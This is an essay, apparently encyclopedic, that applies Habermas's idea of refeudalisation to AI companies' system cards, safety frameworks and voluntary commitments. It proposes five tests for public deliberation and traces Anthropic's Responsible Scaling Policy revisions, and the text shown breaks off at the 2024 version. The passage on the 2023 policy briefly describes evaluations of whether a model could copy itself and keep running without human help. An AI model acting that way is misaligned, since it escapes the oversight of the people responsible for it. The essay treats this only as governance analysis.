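# Refeudalisation and the public safety communications of AI companies

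## Habermas's account of how public debate turned into staged publicity

Refeudalisation is a term in social theory for a change in how powerful organisations deal with the public. The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave it this meaning in a 1962 book. He argued that public debate had once served as a check on rulers, but that companies, parties and state agencies had since come to settle matters among themselves and then win the public's approval through display. The comparison is with the Middle Ages, when a lord displayed his power to the people and did not have to give them reasons.

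The term "refeudalisation" is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI systems publish a great deal about safety while governments are still working out how to regulate them. These publications may let outsiders examine and dispute what a company does, but they may also win goodwill for arrangements in which outsiders had no say. Habermas offers terms for distinguishing these effects. Many scholars doubt the historical account behind those terms, so it matters how useful they are without it.

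*The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (Habermas, 1989) describes how public debate turned into staged publicity. It is the English translation of a book published in German in 1962. Habermas condensed the argument into an encyclopaedia article in 1964, which appeared in English as *The Public Sphere* (Habermas, 1974).

The German word *Öffentlichkeit* can mean the public, the public sphere or publicity, and a translator has to choose each time. By the public sphere, Habermas means the part of social life, separate from the state, in which private people discuss matters of general interest and so form a public opinion that can hold the state to account. "Publicity" in his usage can simply mean making things public, as when a court opens its hearings, which is the word's older sense. Critical publicity is when an organisation opens its information and decisions so that people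 can examine and dispute them. In staged or manipulative publicity, the organisation arranges an event or a document to gain prestige or approval without opening the matter itself to dispute.

### Power on display

Habermas describes medieval Europe as having no separate public sphere. A lord's authority over his land, his household and the people on his land was undivided, so nobody could distinguish public office from private property as modern readers do. People still called some things public, such as a duke's seal. Publicness in this sense was "something like a status attribute" of a person, and a lord displayed it through his badges, weapons, clothes, bearing and manner of speech.

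Habermas uses the term "representative publicness" for the way a feudal lord displayed his own lordship to onlookers, "not for but 'before' the people". "Representative" has a different sense when applied to a member of parliament, who represents voters by acting on their behalf.

The display needed onlookers. At the great feasts of the baroque courts, the common people stood and watched, and they seem to have enjoyed the occasion more than the guests did. Louis XIV turned even getting up and going to bed into daily ceremonies, with his bed on a platform like a stage and a barrier to hold back spectators. But the audience could not question what it saw, and could not even follow some of it, since the Church read the mass and the Bible in Latin. Habermas thinks this secrecy was an inherent part of the display.

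### The public of coffee houses, journals and parliaments

Representative publicness declined as rulers built modern states. Governments separated the public budget from the prince's own money and set up permanent armies and bureaucracies. "Public" came to mean whatever belonged to this apparatus, and everyone who held no office in it became a private person. Many of these private people lived by trade. Each ran their own business, but the rules of trade affected them all, and they began to argue with the authorities about those rules. Habermas considers the way they argued new, because they had no lordly rights to bargain with and relied on giving reasons in front of other people who could answer with their own.

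Members of the public first practised debate by discussing literature. By the first decade of the eighteenth century, London had some 3,000 coffee houses, each with its circle of regulars, and conversation there spread from plays and poems to economic and political disputes. Shopkeepers and craftsmen came as well as gentlemen. In Paris, fashionable hostesses ran salons that played a similar role. Sons of princes and counts met sons of watchmakers there, and almost every major writer of the century used the salons to try out his ideas. Germany had table societies, which were fewer and further removed from practical politics.

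The custom in all these places was to disregard rank during discussion, so that in principle a good argument could win whoever made it. Peter Hohendahl, in his notes to the English version of the encyclopaedia article, sums up the norms behind this as general access, an end to privileges, and the search for general rules with rational justifications.

In politics the same norms produced an unusual demand. Nobles and other estates had long negotiated with princes for a share of power, case by case. Habermas argues that the new public instead opposed the existing power with a "principle of supervision", which required government to conduct its proceedings in the open and defend them to people who could answer back. Full success would have changed what ruling meant, rather than only replacing the rulers.

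Constitutions guaranteed free speech, a free press and free assembly. In the towns, lawyers, doctors, teachers and manufacturers formed political clubs that met to hold their member of parliament to account, so debate moved fairly freely between the towns and parliament. Newspapers carried the debate, often at a loss. Between February and May 1848, people in Paris founded 450 clubs and more than 200 journals.

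### Why the arrangement decayed

Habermas places the decline in the later nineteenth and the twentieth century and attributes it to several causes that reinforced one another. The public grew as workers and others whom the free market served badly entered politics and asked the state for protection, so conflicts that property owners could once treat as private business became public. The state took on economic tasks while private organisations took on public ones, as when unions and employers bypassed parliament by settling terms of work through collective bargaining. A middle zone of associations, parties and agencies also developed, and its members dealt directly with one another.

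Habermas does not treat the welfare state as a mistake, but he objects to where decisions came to be made. Laws had once been, at least ideally, general rules that came out of open argument. Increasingly they were compromises that organised interests reached through pressure and counterpressure in committees and party caucuses. Parliament still met in public, but its members now addressed the voters at home rather than one another. In such sessions "even arguments are transmuted into symbols", which viewers can identify with but cannot reply to.

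The press changed over the same period. The first newspapers only sold news. In the eighteenth century writers began publishing journals to argue their views, and many of these ran at a loss. From the 1830s publishers in Britain, France and the United States found that a cheap paper with many readers could sell advertising space. The economist Karl Bücher described this kind of newspaper as a firm that produces advertising space as a commodity and uses the editorial pages to make it saleable. Publishers then wanted editors who did as they were told. The press became, in Habermas's words, "the gate through which privileged private interests invaded the public sphere". Liberals had relied on private ownership to protect newspapers from the state, but it became a threat to them as well once it was concentrated in large firms.

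Public relations carried the change furthest. Habermas traces the practice to Ivy Lee, an American publicist who worked for Standard Oil and the Pennsylvania Railroad when reformers were attacking big business, and describes its central task as the "engineering of consent". That phrase is the title of a 1947 essay by Edward Bernays, the best-known American theorist of the trade, though Habermas names Lee rather than Bernays. Bernays's work for the American Tobacco Company illustrates the method. In 1929 he had young women light cigarettes during New York's Easter parade, and newspapers reported it as a gesture for women's equality. The company did not have to buy an advertisement, and its interest stayed hidden.

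In Habermas's account, public relations differs from ordinary advertising because it conceals its commercial purpose. An advertisement openly tries to sell something to a consumer. Public relations addresses people as citizens, and the sender appears "in the role of someone interested in the public welfare". The publicist creates news events or supplies journalists with material that looks like documentation, and people come away feeling that they have formed their own view. Besides sales, the firm gains a kind of political credit, the sort of respect people usually reserve for public authorities.

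### The two halves of refeudalisation

Habermas uses "refeudalization" in more than one sense in the book. In the passage on public relations he means a return of aura, as firms "display a showy pomp before customers ready to follow". He then gives what he calls a more exact sense, in which the state copies these methods and addresses its citizens like consumers. Later he applies the term to society as a whole, because public authorities take over economic functions while private organisations take over political ones.

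Habermas's encyclopaedia article combines these strands and gives the most useful version of the account. Large organisations seek "political compromises with the state and with each other", and exclude the public whenever they can. They still need its support, so they seek mass approval through "an apparent display of openness". Refeudalisation is the combination of the two, in which the display replaces a discussion that would have had to come earlier. Neither is enough alone, because officials and firms have always talked in private and a great many organisations advertise.

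Suppose a ministry and an industry association want a rule on food labels. They agree the terms in private over several months. Then they hold a launch with a consumer group on stage, publish an attractive guide, and invite comments on the colour of the label. Everything the public sees may be true, and the label may even be a good one. People can applaud or ignore it, but they cannot reopen the terms, find out which alternatives the parties dropped, or learn what the association gave up and got in return.

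Habermas calls the response that such an occasion invites "acclamation", meaning that the public assents to a decision it took no part in making. In the section of the book titled *Developmental Pathways in the Disintegration of the Bourgeois Public Sphere*, he writes that the public enters the circuit of power only now and then, "brought in only to contribute its acclamation". Elsewhere in the book he notes that "benevolent passivity" will often do instead of applause, because an organisation that people vaguely trust can use their tolerance to neutralise political pressure against it.

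Habermas acknowledges that the feudal comparison has limits, since representative publicness of the old type does not return. A duke had his rank whether or not anybody approved of him, while a modern organisation has to build its standing deliberately, case by case. Its display has political force only if the organisation can credibly suggest that it has votes behind it. The display also draws its authority from the idea it displaces, that of a public which judges for itself, so people may respond to the show of openness by asking for actual openness.

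### Habermas's remedy

Habermas thought the public debate of the coffee houses could not be restored. Some West German lawyers and parliamentarians at the time wanted to keep broadcasters out of the courts and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to protect serious deliberation from showmanship. Habermas thought that shrinking the audience would only weaken what remained of the public's critical role. He proposed instead to extend the demand for publicity beyond state bodies to the organisations that act on the state, above all parties, but also influential media and interest associations.

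An organisation of this kind would have to let its members argue openly, so that its leaders do not simply hand down positions, and connect that internal debate with the debate outside. It would also have to disclose the pressure it puts on government, its ties to other organisations, and where its money comes from and goes. Under these conditions, rival organisations would check one another and the state in public view. A citizen who could no longer hope to influence a ministry by talking in a café might still do so as a member of a union or party with genuine internal debate.

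A judgement based on Habermas's account would be one of degree, since he measures how democratic a society is by how far critical publicity prevails over staged publicity. He also borrows from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills some signs that distinguish a public from a mere mass, such as whether people can answer back. These signs can be used to test particular cases.

Habermas saw two difficulties, one of which was expertise. Max Weber had argued that specialists in a bureaucracy tend to escape the control of any debating body because the debaters know too little. Habermas replied that parties and pressure groups now employ their own specialists, who can check the state's specialists, provided that the members of these organisations can check them in turn. This is plausible where such groups have the staff and the data, but much less so where one side holds nearly all the technical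 knowledge.

The other difficulty is conflict of interest. Public argument presupposes some general interest for people to argue about. If interests simply clash, open discussion yields only a temporary balance of forces. Habermas suggested that growing wealth might ease the competition between needs, and that the danger of nuclear weapons was so total that all parties shared an interest in averting it. Arguments about AI also appeal to a shared catastrophe. Averting a danger to everyone is a strong candidate for a general interest, but the appeal can also disguise a private one. In 1962 Habermas left open which form of publicity would prevail.

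### Did this public ever exist?

In a 1992 essay, the American sociologist Michael Schudson asked whether there had ever been a public sphere of this kind to lose, since talk of decline makes little sense without a better past. He looked at how many people in the United States took part in politics and how far they reasoned together when they did. The record is disappointing on both counts. In the colonial period, many men who had the vote did not use it. Turnout rose steeply in the nineteenth century, but the parties achieved this with parades, spectacle and loyalty, and much of the press consisted of party papers.

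In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, Habermas confined public opinion in the strict sense to Britain from the late seventeenth century and France in the eighteenth. He called his picture "stylized" and acknowledged in a note that his focus on Europe neglected the special features of American development. This omission is a little awkward because his account of the decline of public debate relies on public relations, an American invention.

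A better reply to Schudson separates Habermas's history from his description of how organisations behave. Schudson's evidence counts against the claim that debate used to be better, but not against the claim that organisations bargain out of sight and then seek approval through display. Researchers can check the second claim in a present-day case without studying coffee houses. The evidence does weaken the "re-" in "refeudalisation", which implies a return to an earlier state.

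Habermas's standard for public debate doesn't depend on people having met it in the past. *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (Habermas, 2022) argues that democratic constitutions have carried demanding norms since the late eighteenth century, and that these norms are now part of social reality. Citizens vote on the assumption that their institutions roughly live up to these norms, and protest when the institutions fall too far short. On this view, the theorist's job is to spell out expectations that people already hold.

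### Who was missing, and how many publics there are

The philosopher Nancy Fraser objected on different grounds, that this public excluded people such as women and workers. A rule of disregarding status did nothing for those who were excluded, and among those admitted it favoured people with educated manners. Asking everyone to talk as if they were equals can hide inequality without reducing it.

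Fraser also denied that a single public is the ideal. Excluded groups formed publics of their own, which she called subaltern counterpublics, where they could find words for their situation before taking it to a wider audience. Her main example was the feminist movement of the late twentieth century, with its journals, bookshops and conferences. The movement turned domestic violence from a private trouble into a political issue. People must therefore be able to contest what belongs on the public agenda.

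Much of the evidence for exclusion comes from Habermas himself. He records that the coffee houses admitted only men, against the vigorous protests of London's women, and that the voters of the liberal era were mostly propertied and educated heads of households. In the preface he sets aside a "plebeian public sphere" that history had suppressed. He treated these facts as limits on a good model, whereas Fraser took them to show how the model worked. In 2022 Habermas moved partly toward her view, writing that social movements create counterpublics to correct the media's narrow vision. He still wanted one inclusive public sphere that directs all citizens to the same topics, so that each can judge the issues that politics has to decide.

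Habermas's theory is still disputed. *Public Sphere* (2002), a paper from a conference on argumentation, highlights challenges to its assumption of a single public and its tendency to set aside power, class and culture. The sociologist Simon Susen, in *Critical Notes on Habermas's Theory of the Public Sphere*, argues that the theory cannot explain how differentiated public spheres arose in advanced societies or what political role they play. AI companies also address more than one public. Security researchers, illustrators whose pictures went into training data and parents worried about chatbots are different audiences, and a document that opens a question to debate among the researchers may give the others no information.

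### Whether visibility serves the powerful

John B. Thompson, a British sociologist of the media, attacked the feudal comparison directly. A king at court could largely control who saw him and in what light. A modern politician or executive appears before millions of people he cannot see, who can compare what he says today with what he said last year. However carefully he manages the appearance, he cannot control everything that happens to it afterwards, and a leak, a slip or a recording can ruin him, as the White House tapes ruined Richard Nixon. So the media expose the powerful to risks that no feudal lord faced. Thompson also thought that Habermas had portrayed audiences as far too passive.

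This correction is serious, and it applies to written documents as much as to television. When a company breaks rules it has published, its critics can quote them. Defenders of Habermas can answer that exposure does not give anyone a say. An executive may lose his job over a scandal while the bargain between his organisation and the government stays in place. Exposure also depends on outsiders learning the facts, and the terms of a private compromise are often what they know least about. Both effects can be present at once, and one can judge which dominates by whether anyone had to change a decision after the exposure or only apologise for it.

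### Habermas's later view

In the introduction to a new German edition of the book, around 1990, Habermas conceded that he had been too pessimistic about the ability of a large and varied audience to resist and criticise. He made a similar admission in 2022, saying he had been "probably too sceptical" about the beginnings of the consumer society, and he mentioned the authoritarian climate of West Germany under Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, in which he had written the book. The 2022 admission concerns citizens who withdraw into private life, and in it he retracted nothing about organisations that settle matters out of view.

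The 2022 essay is mainly about digital media. Newspapers and broadcasters send one message from identifiable editors to a large audience, while platforms such as YouTube and Facebook connect users with one another and let anybody publish without an editor. Printing made everyone a potential reader, Habermas writes, and "today digitalisation is making everyone into a potential author". He sees the gain in this, and mentions the Belarusian women who used the new media in their protests against President Lukashenko. But it took a long time for everyone to learn to read, and people have to learn to be authors too. Many users withdraw into circles that confirm what they already believe, and some come to see the general public sphere as one more partial circle. The platform companies profit from the data that users leave behind, but refuse the responsibility for content that newspapers have to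 accept.

Habermas bases part of this argument on a long-term study by Germany's public broadcasters, which found that printed newspapers and magazines reached 60 per cent of people in 2005 and 22 per cent in 2020. Among those aged 14 to 29, the share fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Television and radio held up much better. He conjectures that these shifts have changed how people perceive the public sphere, but says the data to test this are lacking. He argues more firmly that platforms should be liable for what they spread, and calls it a "constitutional imperative" to maintain media that keep public debate inclusive and deliberative.

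In the essay, Habermas describes journalists as processing the material that parties, interest groups and public relations agencies feed into public debate. As newsrooms shrink, more of that material is likely to reach people directly, before anyone has asked informed questions about it. He also argues that a government does not act democratically just by keeping its citizens content with good results, because those results do not carry out a will that the citizens themselves have formed. By the same reasoning, even if a company's safety measures were excellent, the question of who should have decided on them would remain open.

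Habermas's 2022 diagnosis is in some tension with his 1962 one. In 1962 he worried that the public assents too readily to well-managed publicity, and in 2022 that it has split up and no longer follows the same events. An organisation that wants acclamation needs a shared audience, which fragmentation takes away. Fragmentation may also make acclamation less necessary, if people who share no topics cannot put up much joint pressure.

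*A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (Susen, 2023) gives an idea of how scholars treated the thesis in the years before Habermas died in March 2026, aged 96. It sets out the historical, political, economic, technological and sociological arguments for the thesis, and then its limitations. Critics of Habermas's older account have done most damage to its history and its picture of a single public. Its distinction between critical and staged publicity has held up better. Schudson and Fraser can accept it without giving up their criticisms, and Thompson argues that staging often fails, which presupposes that organisations attempt it.

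### What AI companies publish

Most public communication about safety by AI companies takes the form of system cards, safety frameworks or voluntary commitments. A system card, or model card, is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, usually released with the model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early example. Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law requires, often made jointly and at a government's invitation. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made commitments to the White House that included testing their systems before release. The companies write the cards and frameworks themselves and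 have mostly chosen what to include, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some of this disclosure.

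## Five tests for telling public deliberation from managed publicity

A system card can be accurate and detailed whether it belongs to critical or staged publicity, so readers can rarely tell which it is from the document alone. They also need to know how the people behind it reached their decisions and what readers can do after reading it.

Habermas's remedy was open debate inside organisations, and he also used it to measure how public an opinion is. That measure suits a party or a union better than a company, which does not normally claim to speak for its employees, customers and shareholders on public policy. The five tests below are therefore new in this form, though they draw on C. Wright Mills, Habermas's later work and the American sociologist Leon Mayhew.

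### Three sources

Mills contrasted a public with a mass in *The Power Elite* (1956), and Habermas adopted the contrast at the end of his own book. In a public, about as many people express opinions as receive them, and they have "a chance immediately and effectively to answer back". The opinion they form can readily lead to action, even against the authorities, who do not penetrate the discussion. In a mass, a few people express opinions and the rest receive them. Replying is difficult or has no effect, and the authorities control the channels through which opinion might turn into action.

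Mills did not think either condition existed in a pure form. Koller, in *Mills' Anticipation of Habermas' Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, quotes Mills's remark that "social reality is always some sort of mixture of the two". Koller also quotes his definition of democracy, under which the people a decision vitally affects must have an effective voice in it, and those who make it must answer for it publicly.

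Mills's criterion that about as many people express opinions as receive them is of little use for judging safety reports. A company that publishes a report for thousands of readers fails it, but so would any newspaper, court or university. His criteria about whether the public can reply, act on its opinions and remain independent of authority are more useful.

Habermas returned to the subject in *Between Facts and Norms* (German edition 1992). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the closing pages of the 1962 book already outlined the later book's model of democracy. The later book adds a distinction between actors who emerge from the public and actors who merely appear before it. Neighbours who start a campaign about a polluted river emerge from the public. They have to find supporters and keep a debate going, because they have no influence without it.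 A chemical company that joins the debate merely appears before the public. It brings money, staff and official contacts that it acquired elsewhere, and it uses a forum that other people sustain.

Habermas accepts that companies may speak in public, and he thinks doing so constrains them. They cannot openly use the threats and rewards that serve them in private bargaining, so they have to offer reasons that might convince other people. If they use undeclared money to make an opinion prominent, the opinion loses its credibility once the money comes to light.

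The distinction can be hard to apply to individuals. Some researchers who warned early about the dangers of AI later founded or joined companies that build it. Their beliefs may not have changed, but they now speak with a company's resources behind them.

*The New Public* (Mayhew 1997) explains what makes persuasion legitimate by combining Habermas with the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who had compared influence with money. People once accepted banknotes because they could exchange them for gold at the bank. Similarly, a listener can reasonably accept an expert's claim without proof if the expert would have to produce reasons and evidence on demand. Most listeners never ask, but the arrangement is sound as long as somebody could.

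Mayhew argues that professional communicators have cut this link by choosing techniques that spare them from defending their claims. In the chapter *Forums for the redemption of influence*, he calls the result inflation, meaning that claims multiply while their backing does not. One cause is one-sided communication, in which listeners cannot demand the backing. Another is the evasive reply, which recasts the claim without answering the objection. A third is the use of symbols only weakly tied to policy, such as the revolving prison door in a television advertisement for George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign.

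In *The rhetoric of presentation*, Mayhew describes media specialists who regard a high level of information as confusing and dangerous. AI companies differ in this respect, as some system cards run to hundreds of pages. But a long report can still lack backing. If nobody else can repeat any of the tests behind its figures, a reader who doubts them is not much better off than a viewer who doubts the revolving door.

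### The five tests

The tests are questions to put to each case:

1. Where did the parties settle the terms?
2. Can outsiders answer back, with access to the evidence?
3. Can anyone outside the company check its promises and enforce them?
4. Does criticism change the outcome?
5. Is the speaker's interest visible?

The question about terms comes from Habermas's description of refeudalisation and Mills's demand for an effective voice. The terms are the decisions that matter most, such as which dangers count, how much risk is acceptable and who does the testing. Good evidence includes meeting records, successive drafts and a published account of the options that the parties rejected. The question also applies to decisions that people welcome. One of Habermas's examples of acclamation is a social security reform, which he thought citizens should have debated properly because it concerned protections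 that people needed.

A company does not fail this test merely by making decisions in private. An internal policy on dangerous capabilities is an ordinary private decision, but its terms become a public matter when a government relies on them or when the company offers them as a reason not to legislate.

Anyone can post a complaint about a system card, but that is a weak form of answering back. Habermas observes that the freedom to voice an opinion or start a newspaper does not by itself secure public opinion, because people no longer take part on an equal footing. To dispute a safety claim effectively, a critic needs the test questions, the results and often access to the model, as well as the freedom to publish. Mills's criterion of independence also matters, because a third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims) may be cautious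 in public if the company can withdraw its access.

It also matters which outsiders can reply. Habermas describes "quasi-public" opinions that circulate between the serious press and advisory and decision-making bodies, bypassing most of the population. A technical dispute between a company and a dozen evaluators may be genuine and still be quasi-public in this sense, unless journalists, legislators or campaigners bring it to a wider public.

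Enforcement puts into practice Mills's point that opinion should be able to lead to action. Bohman, in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, notes that *Between Facts and Norms* may surprise faithful readers of Habermas, since it builds radical democratic principles into an account of legal and political institutions instead of defending participatory democracy directly. The institutions matter because discussion binds nobody until a legislature or a court acts on it. Outsiders may be able to see that a company skipped a test it had promised but have no way to make the company run it.

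Adut (2012) examines how publicity becomes a resource or a constraint for political actors. A published promise can be both, because it earns the company credit and gives critics something to embarrass it with. Embarrassment is a kind of sanction, but whether it deters a company depends on how much the company would lose, which is usually less than it would lose from a fine or a blocked release.

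The question about criticism comes mainly from Mayhew. In *Rhetoric and reason* he argues that reason gains a foothold in public life only through forums where participants must engage sincerely with the other side and accept good arguments as grounds for decision. A consultation can easily let people exchange views without any obligation to act on good arguments, so the number of participants is poor evidence of deliberation. In his *Foreword* to *Democratizing Inequalities*, the sociologist Craig Calhoun similarly observes that the United States has seen an explosion of new forms of participation since the 1970s but still lacks more effective institutions for democracy.

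A better method is to compare the draft with the final version and look for changes that burden the company, such as a postponed release or a stricter threshold, rather than just clearer wording. Critics are sometimes wrong, and a company that rejects their argument and publishes its reasons has not failed the test on that occasion. But if it rejects every burdensome suggestion over several years, one can reasonably suspect that criticism was never going to change its decisions.

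The visibility of interest test follows from Habermas's remarks about undeclared money. Readers know that an AI company wants to sell AI, but they are less likely to know how a particular proposal affects it. A rule might exempt the company's main products while burdening a competitor, or an expert who praises the rule might depend on the company for funding. Knowing about such interests helps readers decide which claims to check with particular care, though it doesn't refute an argument, since people with an interest in a conclusion are sometimes right.

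The questions about terms and about criticism matter most, because refeudalisation requires both a closed settlement and a display of openness, so the answers do not add up to a score. A company may fail the enforcement test simply because no legislature has acted yet.

The tests also presuppose a particular view of democracy. *Four models of public sphere* describes a different one, a representative liberal tradition in which elites should dominate public debate, with ministers, major parties and large associations heard in proportion to their votes or membership. Somebody who holds this view could accept a private agreement between officials and industry, provided that voters can remove the government afterwards. But companies have neither voters nor members, so this view gives them little claim to a large share of the debate.

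### The same report in two settings

Suppose a company called Alder publishes a forty-page safety report on a new model. Alder concludes that the model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and promises not to release any later model that does. The health ministry announces that it will use Alder's definition of "serious help" for the whole industry.

| Test | Alder passes if | Alder fails if |
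|---|---|---|
| Terms | The ministry had published rival definitions, held open hearings and explained its choice | Alder and the ministry had agreed on the definition before anyone else saw it |
| Answering back | A university team can run the tests on the model and publish whatever it finds | Outside testers need Alder's permission to publish |
| Enforcement | Inspectors see later test results and can block a release | Nobody outside Alder sees later results, and no law covers the promise |
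| Criticism | Biologists show that the tests were too easy, and Alder repeats them and postpones the release | Alder thanks the biologists and releases the model on the planned day |
| Interest | A lobbying register shows that Alder pressed for this definition, which exempts its cheaper models | Alder pressed for it through a charity that it secretly funds |

The forty pages can be identical in both columns. Real cases are likely to be mixed. If parliament wrote the privately agreed definition into law and appointed inspectors, Alder would pass the enforcement test and still fail the test on terms. This would be better than an empty promise, but the inspectors would be enforcing a definition that the public had no part in choosing.

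### Rival explanations

A company can fail several of these tests for reasons that have little to do with refeudalisation. Four other explanations are possible, and more than one can apply in the same case.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the industry it oversees. In a classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let a new major airline start up since 1938. The established airlines did not need public support for this. In *Influence*, Mayhew distinguishes power, such as threatening an official's job to obtain a favour, from influence, such as changing readers' minds with an editorial. Capture can work without influencing the public, and often works better when the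 public isn't paying attention.

Capture predicts that a company will put little effort into public display where its private access is enough, and that the rules will tend to favour established firms. Refeudalisation predicts a private settlement accompanied by an appeal to citizens. Captured officials also talk about the public good, so such talk does not distinguish the two. A more useful test is whether the arrangement depended on public assent, for example because a sceptical legislature had to approve it.

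In pre-emption by self-regulation, a firm adopts voluntary measures that reduce the demand for binding rules. (In American law, pre-emption also has the separate meaning of federal law overriding state law.) The firm does not have to strike a deal with anyone, and the measures can be real and useful. Firms would probably announce them when a bill is gaining support and relax them once the threat has passed. Economists have modelled this behaviour, and experimenters have tested parts of it.

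Refeudalisation does not imply that timing, or even that the company wants to avoid a law, since a company may campaign for a law whose terms it helped to settle. Public lobbying for a strict and binding rule is therefore hard to explain on the pre-emption account, but it fits both refeudalisation and capture if the company also helped to draft the rule in private.

A third explanation is that officials depend on the companies for technical information. Officials who have no wish to exclude the public may still write a rule with the companies because only the companies know what their models can do. Even Trenz, who wants states to regulate the internet together with civil society, concludes in *Democracy in the digital public sphere* that states will need the digital industry's know-how.

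If dependence is the main cause, company influence should be strongest on technical matters such as test methods and much weaker on fines or whistleblower protection, which lawyers and legislators understand. It should also shrink when a government hires its own testers or when independent researchers get access to the models. If refeudalisation is the better explanation, the parties will go on excluding outsiders who know enough to take part. A government that builds a competent testing body and then ignores its advice in favour of a private agreement would be good evidence for refeudalisation.

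Finally, voluntary practices can become law. Some companies try a practice, others copy it, and legislators eventually require it and add penalties. In the United States, states and cities have made the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules published by a private association, legally binding. On this explanation, weak early promises are a stage on the way to stronger ones, and obligations should tighten over time. Judging the arrangement at the voluntary stage would then make it look worse than it turns out to be.

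Hardening is the most difficult rival explanation to separate from refeudalisation, because a statute that copies a company's text is compatible with both. The legislative process can help distinguish them. If members open the text to amendment and adopt changes that the companies opposed, the law has done more than ratify a private settlement. If the text passes unchanged and the companies' own account of it is the main argument for it, Habermas's description fits better.

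### What would count against refeudalisation

Refeudalisation risks becoming an explanation that no evidence could contradict. A private meeting between a company and a minister can be read as a settlement, a published report as staged openness, and a concession to critics as buying them off. A researcher therefore needs to decide, before looking at the cases, which findings would count against the idea.

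The clearest sign of public deliberation would be a decision that changed after people outside the deal saw its terms and objected, where the company had resisted the change and lost something by it. An open debate that ended with a government imposing terms over industry objections would also count, however polished the industry's publicity. So would an arrangement that began with competing public proposals, even if the companies eventually got most of what they wanted, because winning an open argument is not refeudalisation.

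Managed publicity seeks the public's assent, so the label would not fit either if only specialists read safety reports and companies made no use of them with voters or legislators. This is hard to establish, since Habermas allows that vague tolerance can serve instead of applause. A reasonable minimum for applying the label is that some minister, legislator or company executive cites the published material as a reason why the public need not ask for more.

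Trenz describes an acclamatory public sphere, in which publicity generates support for rulers and people no longer hold them to democratic standards. He thinks publicity is unlikely to break completely from criticism in practice, because violations of democratic norms tend to provoke protests that appeal to those norms. If he is right, complete refeudalisation should be rare and most cases should include vocal critics. But a company can face years of objections without changing what it does, so the test about outcomes is harder to pass than Trenz's standard.

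No finding about AI companies could show that the feudal comparison itself is sound. Goode, in *Excavations*, calls the links between representative publicness and modern media spectacle thin. Someone who agrees with him can still use all five tests and call the result something other than refeudalisation.

The most serious practical problem is missing evidence. Companies and officials who settle terms in private have little reason to keep a record that others can read, so the researcher may find only a joint announcement. The lack of a record does not show whether they made a bargain. The result of the test on terms is then unknown, and the case can be only weak evidence of refeudalisation, even if the company does badly on the other tests.

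## Safety frameworks and how companies have revised them

Safety frameworks suit the five tests well because they are written promises whose versions readers can compare. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first, and eleven other companies had adopted something similar by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the policy's central promise and explained why at length. The policy can therefore look like display, because Anthropic could withdraw it, or like a contribution to public argument, because Anthropic gave reasons that others then disputed.

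### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) called the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put a chess program at level 1 and its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2, because Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without human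 help.

Each level required its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at great expense. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try for many hours to extract dangerous help and fail. If the company's ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them, it would pause training or delay release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

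Anthropic timed its tests to catch a dangerous model before training had gone too far. It had to test a model each time the model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without better training techniques. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold six times lower than the level at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the threshold would be 100. A model that passed its test at 90 units would be tested again at 360, where it would exceed the threshold while still well short of 600.

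Anthropic then had to stop training unless the next level's safeguards were already in place. If closer study showed the test was too cautious, the company could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the threshold, training stayed on hold until the safeguards were in place. If it had already crossed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

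Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company had set up to help oversee it, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and in a footnote the company rejected the idea that other firms' dangerous models could make its own acceptable.

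Anthropic's policy was a private document, judged by where the parties settled its terms. ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, gave Anthropic substantial advice, and the public had no part in the process. That mattered more once lawmakers began using such frameworks as models.

### Four revisions in thirty months

The second version, of October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but replaced many of the procedures supporting it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it did not think anyone could yet estimate such margins with confidence. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, and a model's ability to replicate itself no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. On its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) also lists four lapses under the first version, including a round of tests that finished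 three days late and tests in one area that were not designed to establish the margin. Outsiders could hardly have found these lapses on their own, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.

A less visible change, which Williams and Freund point out, was a footnote in the second version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. So the pledge had depended on what competitors did since 2024, although few readers seem to have understood this.

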